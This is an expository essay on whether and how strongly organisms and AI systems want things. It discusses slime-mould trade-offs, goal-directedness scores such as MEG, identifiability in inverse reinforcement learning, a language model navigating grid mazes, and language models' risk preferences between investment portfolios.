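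These experiments show more than a simple measure of persistence would. In the shade, the moulds always went to the richer food, so their choices only ranked the foods. Adding light showed roughly how much richer the food had to be to make up for exposure to light.

Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes a later experiment by the same two biologists, which tested starved and fed moulds with three concentrations of oatmeal, each in light or darkness. The starved moulds were more likely to accept light to get rich food. Starvation could have made them want food more or made light matter less to them, and the choices would look the same either way.

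Biologists could measure the harm separately by comparing how fast moulds grow in light and in darkness. This would show whether the moulds accept light when the extra food makes up for the lost growth, but not how much growth matters to them.

An obstacle can also deter a mould less with experience. In a study that Reid reviews, moulds had to cross a bridge containing quinine to reach food. At first they showed a clear aversion to it, but this faded over five days. Moulds that were used to quinine still avoided caffeine, so they hadn't just become tired or less sensitive in general. If we ignored this habituation and measured their hunger by how readily they crossed the quinine, as Miller did with rats, we might wrongly conclude that they got hungrier every day.

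In another experiment, Nakagaki and colleagues measured an exchange rate from the shape of the mould's body. They had *Physarum* connect two pieces of food with a single tube that had to pass through a brightly lit region. The tube bent at the border so that more of its length lay in the dark, and it bent more when the light was brighter. Reid compares this to how light bends when it passes from air into water.

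We can read an exchange rate from the bend if we assume that the tube follows the path with the lowest total cost. Let each centimetre in the dark cost n₁ and each centimetre in the light cost n₂, and measure the tube's angle on each side from a line at right angles to the border. The cheapest path is the one where

sin(angle in the dark) / sin(angle in the light) = n₂/n₁

If the angles are 60 degrees and about 26 degrees, the ratio is 2, so a centimetre in the light has twice the cost of one in the dark. Multiplying both costs by a thousand wouldn't move the tube. In a similar case from the experiment, the tube took the same path when the whole area was lit as when it was all dark, because the mould seeks the shortest route whether it finds every centimetre unpleasant or none of them.

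### A third dish of oatmeal

Exchange rates may not be stable even within one mould. In 2011 Latty and Beekman gave moulds a choice between a dish with 3% oatmeal in the dark and a dish with 5% oatmeal in bright light. The science journalist Ed Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* that they chose each about equally often. When the biologists added a third dish, with 1% oatmeal in the dark, the moulds mostly ignored it, but about 80% now chose the 3% dish and about 20% chose the 5% dish.

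When a slime mould had two dishes to choose from, darkness made up for having 3% oatmeal instead of 5%, but when there was a third dish, the mould preferred the dark 3% dish to the lit 5% one. The amount of food a mould will give up to avoid light therefore depends on what else is on offer. Language models can show menu effects too.

A change in choice sharpness (β) can't explain the result. An even split means that β times the utility gap is 0, so the gap is 0 and changing β would leave the split even. The noisy-choice rule also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on a third, but here they changed from 1:1 to 4:1.

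Yong's conclusion that a mould attaches no intrinsic value to a dish, and only compares the dishes in front of it, doesn't follow from the result, as *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows. Once a mould starts building a tube to a dish, the fluid flowing through the tube thickens it, which increases the flow. In the paper's model, each dish has a fixed quality, and commitment to a dish grows faster the more of it there already is. With one setting, the best of three dishes gets 36% of the commitment and the others get 32% each; with another, the best gets 96%. The amount of flow needed for such strong commitment rises with the number of dishes, so adding a dish can change the mould's preferences without changing the quality of the other dishes.

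This explanation doesn't fully fit the 2011 experiment. If two dishes had the same quality in the model, adding a third couldn't make it favour either, because it would treat them identically. For the model to be right, the 3% dish must already have been slightly better, though a limited number of trials could still have split evenly. Comparison explains the direction of the change more directly, since a better dish in the dark looks good next to a poor dish in the dark. But the model shows that menu effects alone don't prove that a mould has no fixed values.

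Other simple organisms lack even a consistent ranking of their options. One is *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, among three odours at particular doses, worms preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. No utility function fits these choices, so there is no utility scale on which to measure how much more the worms want one odour than another.

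The time slime moulds take to choose is also informative, but in a different way from people's response times in the last section. Reid describes a study in which moulds chose between three identical food sources and took longer when all three were poor than when all three were rich. The simplest drift-diffusion model doesn't explain this, because only the difference between options matters in that model, and there was none in either case. Food makes the mould contract faster and become more fluid, so richer food may speed up its movements regardless of how much the mould values it. The speed is therefore not clear evidence of how much the mould wants food at all, which choices between foods can't show either.

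### Graded goals or graded stability

McShea thinks that even very simple systems have goals to some degree. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that something outside a system, such as a food gradient or the light in the sky, guides it towards its goal. This guidance lets the system recover from mistakes, and they think a system can have any amount of it. They even count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, because gravity directs it to the bottom. They think a bacterium also has agency, because it controls parts of itself, such as the flagellum that drives it through the water.

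The rock is a problem for the scores because every move it makes takes it closer to the bottom. Its persistence and plasticity are therefore both 1, while *E. coli* has a persistence of about 0.04. Correcting for gravity as an outside influence, like the wall of the dish, wouldn't solve this. A rock with no goal would also fall every time, so R would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero. Lee and McShea say that their scores can't show whether a system has a goal. They are for comparing systems that we already agree have one.

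Sceptics doubt that recovery from a disturbance shows anything more than stability. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl from any side and after any push, and it returns faster in a steeper bowl. Nagel ruled the marble out because it has no internal parts that adjust to one another to keep it on course. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, replies that no version of this approach has both excluded the marble and identified a single goal for each system that has one. Identifying a single goal is hard for the *E. coli* in the films, because they can't digest the attractant in the channel. Their goal might be the attractant itself or the food that such chemicals usually come with, and they would swim the same way in either case.

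Okasha also notes that the supposed examples of goal-directedness have little in common. Knowing how a salmon finds its home stream doesn't help explain how a salamander regrows a leg. People readily see purpose where there is none, so these processes may seem alike only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. Persistence doesn't fit people very well either, since we often drop a goal for no good reason.

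The trade-offs that *Physarum* makes are not enough to answer the sceptic. A ray of light bends at the surface of water just as the mould's tube bends at the edge of the lit region, and nobody thinks the ray wants to get anywhere. A bead between two springs also comes to rest at a point that depends on the ratio of their strengths.

The mould does better on William James's test of whether a system can find a way round an obstacle. In another experiment that Reid describes, a U-shaped barrier stood between the mould and some sugar. A marble rolling towards the sugar would have stayed in the bottom of the U, like the iron filings against the card. The mould could get out because it avoids the trail of slime it leaves behind and so keeps trying new ground. When the researchers covered the whole dish with slime beforehand, the mould couldn't pick out its own trail and was much less efficient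 at getting round the barrier. This is good evidence that the mould does something a marble can't. But the added slime presumably didn't make the sugar less attractive, so how well a mould gets round the barrier depends on its memory of where it has been as well as on how much it wants the sugar.

Okasha himself suggests that a process is goal-directed if an inner state of the system represents the goal and helps to bring it about. The representation needn't be conscious. On this view, we would have to look inside a bacterium or a slime mould to find out whether it has a goal, and we might also learn whether *E. coli*'s goal is the attractant or the food. But two cells could represent the same goal and pursue it with very different persistence, so we couldn't learn from the representation how strongly either cell wants it.

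## A simulated mouse and a score that ignores the size of utilities

Okasha proposes looking inside a system to find its goal. Without looking inside, we can also measure how much better we predict a system's behaviour if we assume it has a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this usefulness for prediction is what justifies attributing goals to a system at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

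Their main example is a simulated mouse in the middle of a row of squares. A block of cheese lies to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse can see where the cheese is, and it makes one move, either towards the cheese or away from it. Scoring the mouse takes four steps:

1. Choose a candidate utility function. Here it gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every average utility that a mouse could get in this maze, from −1 to +1, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
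3. Pick whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse.
4. Subtract how well a coin flip would have predicted it.

With only one decision to make, the behaviours in step 2 all follow the noisy-choice rule, each with its own choice sharpness β.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its average utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the most random way to get 0.6 is to go to the cheese 80% of the time wherever it is. The utility gap between getting and missing the cheese is 2, so e^(2β) must equal the odds of four to one, which makes β equal to ln 2. To measure how well this model predicts the mouse, we take the logarithm of the probability it gave to each move and average them:

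0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin flip gives every move a probability of 0.5, so it scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the best model's score minus the coin flip's, which is 0.19. If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best model would predict every move with certainty and score 0. The MEG would then be 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The best β for the perfect mouse is infinite. For the dog that always took the meat, this meant β had no best estimate. MEG avoids this problem because it measures how well the best model predicts, which stays finite however large β gets.

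MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. They suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, but leave this out for simplicity.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" interprets MEG as the amount of evidence that an agent is pursuing the goal instead of moving at random. More decisions can provide more evidence. A perfect mouse that makes ten left-or-right choices on its way to the cheese can score up to 6.9, but it doesn't necessarily want the cheese ten times as much as the mouse that makes one. Evidence can also be strong when the attraction is weak. Over 100 trials, the 80% mouse's moves would typically be over 200 million times more likely under the best model than under coin flips, even though it would still miss the cheese a fifth of the time.

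### Doubling the value of the cheese

If we double the mouse's utilities to +2 and −2, the best β halves. The product of β and the utility gap stays the same, so the model makes the same predictions and the mouse gets the same score. The score also stays the same if we multiply the utilities by a thousand or add a constant to them.

Doubling the utilities would change the score if we fixed β in advance. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour often set β to 1 in the noisy-choice rule. For the perfect mouse, the average logarithm is then −ln(1 + e^(−2)), or −0.13, with the original utilities, and −ln(1 + e^(−4)), or −0.018, with the doubled ones. The mouse would seem more goal-directed towards 2U than towards U, although both describe the same preferences.

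For the 80% mouse, the error is in the opposite direction. With doubled utilities and a β of 1, the model predicts that the mouse will reach the cheese 98% of the time, so each miss greatly lowers the model's score. The table shows how much better each model scores than a coin flip.

| | Perfect mouse | 80% mouse |
|---|---|---|
| U, β fixed at 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 2U, β fixed at 1 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
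| U, β fitted | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 2U, β fitted | 0.69 | 0.19 |

Fitting β is the right solution if we want equivalent utility functions to get equal scores. But it prevents MEG from measuring absolute strength, since a mouse that values the cheese at 1 gets the same score as one that values it at 1,000 if they behave the same way.

### A cliff, some wind and a wider goal

When a task takes several moves, the value of each move depends on the agent's later choices, which are also noisy. MacDermott and colleagues calculate these values backwards from the last move. They then adjust β until the model's average utility matches the real agent's, raising β if the model's average is too low and lowering it if the average is too high.

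They tried this in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner while avoiding a cliff along the top row. On each move, wind has a 30% chance of carrying it one extra square upwards. The agent gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

An agent that followed the best possible policy scored 37.8. With 10% of its moves random it scored 2.4, and with 50% random it scored 0.20. The first drop is surprisingly steep for an agent that still makes the right move most of the time. A likely explanation is that the noisy-choice rule makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas this agent is as likely to blunder at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else, so no single β can fit its behavior well.

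MacDermott and colleagues can also score an agent without choosing a utility function in advance. They train a neural network to find a utility function that predicts the agent well, and use that function's score. The agent with 10% random moves scored 26.1 by this method. It was therefore quite predictable, although modelling it as a noisy pursuer of the real rewards did not predict it well.

A second experiment made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. Each of the four agents followed the best policy for its own version of the task.

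| Squares in the goal | Score for the real rewards | Score for a fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real rewards fell by more than half as the goal widened to three squares, then rose slightly. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when a goal is easier, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it.

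A mouse has four exits to choose from. If only one has cheese behind it and the mouse always picks that exit, it scores ln 4, or 1.39. If two have cheese, the most random way to get it every time is to use both exits equally often. Even though the mouse still gets cheese every time, the model now gives each of its choices a probability of 0.5 instead of 1, so the score falls to ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69.

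But suppose the mouse always takes the left exit. A utility function that rewards only the cheese on the left predicts this perfectly, so the score is 1.39 again. The same thing happened in CliffWorld, where the agents headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the agents' behavior well, however wide the goal was. The neural network may not find the best utility function, so the scores in the last column are lower bounds. This is why the first one can be lower than the score for the real rewards.

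Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed another score based on evidence. They imagine producing a policy either by picking one at random or by picking a reward function at random and then finding a near-optimal policy for it. A policy that is three times as likely to come from the second method as from the first scores 3. In practice, they train a classifier to estimate this ratio. In small random environments, its most useful feature was whether the policy kept the agent where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so this score can't measure the size of rewards either.

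### Mazes without cheese

A fitted utility function is informative only if we limit what it can reward. If it could reward the agent's own moves, every agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the maximum score, because we could say that it wanted to make those moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

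Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, use the same mouse to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that in a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for cheese may behave just like one wandering about. MEG is 0 for both, and no behaviour could score higher. The same problem arises if we replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They also ask "How bad do you need your want to be?" and whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

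These cases would be serious objections to MEG as a measure of wanting, because a mouse doesn't stop wanting cheese when there is none in the maze. They are much less serious for a measure of evidence, since a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants it. Having to choose a candidate goal doesn't make the score subjective either, because two people who choose the same goal and the same maze will get the same number. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that we can't give one number for how goal-directed the mouse is in general.

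They also object that such scores can fail to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow.

### Two mice and an electric shock

Imagine a bold mouse and a timid mouse that both always go to the cheese. Each scores 0.69. We electrify the floor in front of the cheese on a random half of the trials, and both mice can see when the current is on. The bold mouse still goes to the cheese every time, but the timid mouse goes only when the current is off.

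Their scores now depend on which utility function we use. In the table, a mouse that gets neither cheese nor a shock has a utility of 0.

| Candidate utility function | Bold mouse | Timid mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese +1, shock 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cheese +1, shock −0.5 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Cheese +1, shock −2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Whichever fits best | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If we count only the cheese, the timid mouse scores 0, as if it didn't care about cheese, because it goes to the cheese exactly half the time. If we also count the shock and fit how bad it is for each mouse separately, both mice score 0.69 again. The mice now differ in their fitted utility functions, where the cheese outweighs the shock for the bold mouse and the shock outweighs the cheese for the timid one. The score shows only that each mouse is perfectly predictable once we know its utility function.

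We could learn more by raising the current until even the bold mouse stopped, much as the Columbia psychologists did with rats. This would give us an exchange rate between cheese and current for each mouse, but that rate would have the same limits as Ada's steps.

MEG also describes an agent only in the situations where we have watched it. Before we switched on the current, we could not tell the two mice apart. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical agents can get very different scores if different first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

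### Where the scale of reward comes from

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does, by inferring its reward function, which specifies how much utility the agent gets at each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions would still be possible if we could watch an agent for ever.

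Suppose that the agent follows the noisy-choice rule and that we know its β. Skalse and colleagues proved that its behaviour then determines its reward function, except for two kinds of change:

- We can give the agent a bonus for entering a state and take it back when the agent leaves, with an adjustment if the agent values later rewards less. The bonus cancels out, so it never makes one move better than another.
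- We can move reward between the possible results of a single move, as long as the average stays the same. If a move leads to one of two squares with equal probability, it doesn't matter whether they pay 4 and 6 or 5 and 5.

Doubling every reward is not among these changes. If we know that the 80% mouse has a β of 1, the gap in reward between getting and missing the cheese must be ln 4, or about 1.39. Doubling that gap would raise the odds from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, and the mouse would get the cheese 94% of the time.

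The scale here comes from β, which we can't learn from the same behaviour, so this still doesn't give us the absolute strength that choices couldn't give us before. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that multiplying the rewards by a number has the same effect as multiplying β by it, just as with the dog's choices between meat and biscuit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competing agents. Watching one mouse in many mazes doesn't help, because doubling its rewards and halving its β leaves its predicted behaviour the same in all of them.

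An agent that makes no mistakes reveals even less, because we can multiply its rewards by any positive number without changing its choices, as we did with Ada's utilities. A noisy agent with a known β reveals more because it makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But this depends on its noise having exactly the form we assume, and Skalse and colleagues point out that with many other kinds of noise, the agent's choices wouldn't reveal the size of the gaps.

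Skalse and Abate also prove that if an agent's behaviour changes smoothly with its rewards, the scale of those rewards must sometimes affect it, unless the agent behaves the same way whatever the rewards are. To see why, take any two reward functions and multiply both by 0.1, then by 0.01, and so on. Both approach zero reward. If scale made no difference, the behaviour each produces would stay the same throughout. But if behaviour changes smoothly, both behaviours must also approach that of an agent with no rewards, so they must have been identical from the start. The result doesn't apply to perfectly rational agents because their behaviour doesn't change smoothly. They always take the cheese if it is worth anything at all, and this changes abruptly when its value reaches zero.

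So the size of rewards can change how a noisy agent behaves. If a programmer doubled a simulated mouse's rewards and left its β alone, the mouse would get the cheese more often.

Not knowing the scale of an agent's rewards is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and Abate proved that, with unlimited data, assuming the wrong β makes the inferred rewards too large or too small overall, but they still rank all policies correctly. Mistakes about how the agent's moves affect its surroundings, or about how much it discounts later rewards, can do far more damage. A wrong β can also matter when data is limited. In small-grid tests, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its effect depended on the number of demonstrations, and that it seemed better to assume a β slightly too low than too high.

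Adding a constant to an agent's utilities can also change its behavior. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for studying travel, notes that adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if we control the number of steps. Suppose a mouse loses 1 for each step and gets 10 for eating the cheese, which ends the trial. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, the mouse gains 1 every time it moves and may do better by wandering than by eating. Adding 2 to its total utility for the trial wouldn't change which option is better.

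### A language model in a maze

We may not know which goal a real AI system has, and it may fail for reasons that have little to do with how strongly it wants something. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a relatively small open-weight model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave it a text map of a square grid that showed walls, its own position and a goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time and could always see the whole map.

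The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% on the densest mazes.

This share fell when there were more walls, and it is far more likely that the model found those grids harder to solve than that it wanted to reach the goal less. The researchers had also set it to reason only briefly, because otherwise it failed to finish on large or dense grids. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, as we would expect if performance depended on how hard the route was to find.

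The model also went towards keys that it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the instructions still explained that keys open doors, so the model may have treated the key as a means to the goal rather than wanting it for its own sake.

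Arghal and colleagues then looked for the model's internal representation of the grid. They trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts what is in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70% of squares. It located the agent and the goal to within two steps on average, but was much worse at finding walls.

The researchers then checked whether each wrong move would have been right if the grid had matched the decoded map. On average, 57.9% would have been. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Similarly, the person searching for heat under the metal plate could want to find it and still move the wrong way.

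That explanation is sensible, but the 57.9% figure is weaker evidence for it than it seems. There are only four moves and often more than one is optimal, so some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by luck. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grids did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded maps and about 87% on the real grids. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid.

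Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded maps did worse because they used only the probe's best guess for the positions of the agent and the goal. When the researchers counted a move as correct if it was optimal for any of several likely positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But more moves count as correct under this looser test whether or not the model uses anything like these maps.

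The model's activity also showed signs of planning. A similar probe predicted the next move from this activity with 41.5% accuracy before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for random guesses. Before reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

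To test whether the model was using this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in one layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but doing it in all layers at once always did. The information that guides the model may be spread over many layers, and what a probe can read in one layer may not be enough to steer it. Even an accurate map would show only where the model places the goal. To learn what the model would give up to reach the goal, we would still need to put a cost on getting there.

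## Language models choosing between investments

Getting a higher return from an investment usually means accepting more risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and seven models that anyone can download, which of two investment portfolios they preferred. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, which measures how widely the return varies around its average. Each model had to answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first.

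A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For every token that could come next, the model computes a score called a logit. Software then turns the logits into probabilities by the same noisy-choice rule that we used for the dog's meat and biscuit. If u(A) and u(B) are the logits of the two letters, then

odds of A over B = exp([u(A) − u(B)] / τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which the person running the model can set. A logit gap of 2 gives odds of 7.4 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability that the model writes the letter with the higher logit approaches 1.

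To connect logits with preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio's logit is κ times its utility, plus a constant that is the same for both portfolios and cancels out. So κ is the number of logits that one unit of utility adds, and choice sharpness β is κ/τ. They also assume a simple form for the utility:

V = expected return − ρ × second moment

The second moment is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the expected return. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and portfolio B has 12% and 30%. Their second moments are 464 and 1,044. With a ρ of 0.004, A has a utility of 6.14 and B has 7.82, so B is better. A becomes better once ρ exceeds 4/580, or about 0.0069.

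So ρ is the number of points of return that a model gives up to lower the second moment by one. It was positive for all twelve models, so they were all risk-averse. It ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3, which would prefer portfolio A.

### Equal dislike of risk, unequal κ

If we put the utilities into the formula for the odds, we get

log-odds of A over B = (κ/τ) × difference in return − (κρ/τ) × difference in second moment

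A researcher can estimate from many choices how much the log-odds change with each extra point of return and with each extra unit of second moment. Dividing one estimate by the other gives ρ, because κ/τ cancels. But the researcher can estimate only the ratio κ/τ from these choices, not κ and τ separately.

Buchanan and Foster could work out κ because they knew the temperature. For the five closed models, they set it to 1 and asked about each pair of portfolios many times. For the seven downloadable models, they read the logits directly, before temperature was applied. If a company ran its model at an undisclosed temperature, an outsider could still estimate ρ from the model's choices, but not κ.

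Gemma 4, a downloadable model from Google, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, both have a ρ of about 0.004, but their values of κ are 1.482 and 0.393, respectively. At a temperature of 1, Gemma 4 would choose B from the two portfolios above about 92% of the time, and Haiku would choose it about 66%.

We can't tell from the models' choices whether Gemma 4 wants return more than Haiku does or only chooses more sharply. If we multiplied all of Gemma 4's utilities by 3.77 and gave it Haiku's κ, every predicted choice would stay the same. In that version, Gemma 4 cares nearly four times as much about both return and risk, and turns utility into logits exactly as Haiku does. κ has a definite value for each model only because Buchanan and Foster measure utility in percentage points of return. This makes κ a useful measure of how reliably a model responds to an extra point of return,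 but using that unit means assuming that a point is worth the same to every model.

Nobody can read a utility directly from a human brain, and reading a language model's logits doesn't reveal the scale of its utilities either. At a temperature of 1, the gap between two logits is the log-odds of the two answers, so reading the logits only gives us the exact probabilities that we could otherwise estimate by asking thousands of times. If a programmer doubled both the logits and the temperature, the model would write the same texts with the same probabilities.

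Buchanan and Foster also changed κ on purpose. They trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to have the same very low ρ of 0.0001 but a κ of 1, 2 or 4. Afterwards they measured κ at 1.001, 2.003 and 3.991. Although we know that the training pushed the logit gap for each pair of portfolios towards κ times the difference in utility, we can't say whether the third copy wants return four times as much as the first or chooses four times as sharply, because the training target contained only the product of the two. At a temperature of 4, the third copy should choose between two portfolios almost exactly as the first does at a temperature of 1.

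The training also shows that a developer can choose a model's attitude to risk. One copy trained toward a ρ of 0.0001 ended at 0.000087, and another trained toward 0.0045 ended at 0.00456. Both ended close to their targets, but the targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals implied by Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, contrary to what they report.

Without such training, κ depends heavily on the prompt's format and on which pairs of portfolios are compared. When a compact table replaced the sentences in the prompt, Gemma 4's κ fell from 1.48 to 1.16 and its ρ hardly changed. When the researchers drew pairs at random instead of picking the most informative ones, its κ rose to 2.03, again with little change in ρ. If logits rose linearly with utility, the choice of pairs wouldn't affect κ. The logit gap probably grows more slowly once two portfolios are very different, as the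 most informative pairs tend to be.

κ also rose when the models explained their thinking before answering. Llama 3.1 8B's κ went from 0.039 to 0.182, and Qwen 3 8B's roughly doubled. Writing a few sentences of explanation probably made Llama's answers more predictable, which seems more likely than that it made Llama want return almost five times as much.

The exchange rate can also vary with the prompt. Llama's ρ was 0.0091 with the main prompt, 0.0058 with slightly different wording and 0.00015 with the table, so changing the layout removed nearly all of its risk aversion.

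### A third portfolio that is worse than both

Before estimating ρ and κ, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the models chose as if they had stable utilities, and found that in most ways they did. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability every time. If a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it nearly always preferred the first to the third. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the least consistent, at 86%.

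The order of the options mattered more. When offered two identical portfolios, most of the models strongly favoured one of the letters labelling them. The researchers therefore showed each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. Among the seven downloadable models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good.

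The models did worst when the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the other two. Under the noisy-choice rule, this shouldn't change the odds between the original two, but it did for all twelve models. Adding a third dish of oatmeal changed the odds for slime moulds too, and *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) cites studies in which a clearly inferior decoy changed them for people.

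Buchanan and Foster measured this with an index. If D is the size of the change in the log-odds, the index is

2 / (1 + e^D)

which is 1 if nothing changes and approaches 0 as the change grows. The average ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the intensity of their preferences isn't, and that this shows up in choices only when the options are nearly equal. For example, a change in the log-odds from 5 to 3 still leaves a model choosing the same portfolio at least 95% of the time. An equally large change from 1 to −1 takes it from 73% to 27%.

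The index measures changes in log-odds, which depend on κ, so it does not establish that Gemma 4 has the least stable preferences or that Llama 3.1 8B has the most stable. Suppose the extra portfolio changes the difference in utility by one point of return for both models. With Gemma 4's κ of 1.482, the log-odds change by 1.482 and the index is 0.37. With Llama's κ of 0.039, the log-odds change by 0.039 and the index is 0.98. Llama would appear far more stable even though the change in utility was the same for both models.

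To compare the models in units of utility, we can convert the index back to a change in log-odds and divide by κ. The table does this for the downloadable models. For most of the others, the researchers had to estimate the odds from repeated answers, so chance differences between the answers would look like an effect of the third portfolio.

| Model | κ | Index | Change in log-odds | Change in points of return |
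|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.311 | 0.644 | 0.74 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.162 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.098 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.249 | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |

Gemma 4 goes from least stable to most stable, and Llama 3.1 8B goes from most stable to second-least stable. The general finding still holds, because even Gemma 4's preferences shifted by the equivalent of almost two points of return.

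These conversions are only indicative, because each index is an average over many sets of portfolios and the formula isn't linear. Suppose a third portfolio has no effect in half of the sets and changes the log-odds by 10 in the other half. The average index is 0.5, which converts to a change of 1.1, but the true average change is 5. The conversion always understates the true average change when effects are uneven, so the last two columns are closer to minimums than to estimates. For Gemma 4 to be as unstable as Llama in points of return, its true average would have to be at least 6.1 instead of 2.73, which is possible if a few of its changes were very large.

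The three copies of Llama give a cleaner comparison, because their training differed only in κ. As κ rose, the index fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then 0.50. Buchanan and Foster suggest that a larger κ makes a model more sensitive to the details of each option, so that an extra option leads it to re-evaluate the others. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because the index would still have dropped to about 0.80 if the third portfolio had changed utilities equally in all three copies. The rest suggests that the third portfolio also changed utilities more in the copy with a κ of 4, by 0.28 points of return compared with 0.10 in the copy with a κ of 1.

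Log-odds are the better unit for someone who lets a model invest their money, because they determine how often an irrelevant option will change what the model buys. Points of return are better for measuring how much the model's valuations move.

### Paying for a better hotel room

Two studies of hotel bookings show how misleading it can be to compare models without dividing out the scale. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had three models choose between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel for a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, access to the hotel club and a few other features. From 240 choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave each feature.

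Llama 3.3 70B's willingness to pay for club access was HK$1,874 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was HK$849, even though Gemini's weight on access was about five times as large (9.94, compared with 1.94 for Llama). Willingness to pay is the weight on access divided by the weight on price, converted to money, and Gemini's weight on price was more than eleven times as large as Llama's. Human guests in an earlier study would have paid HK$437.

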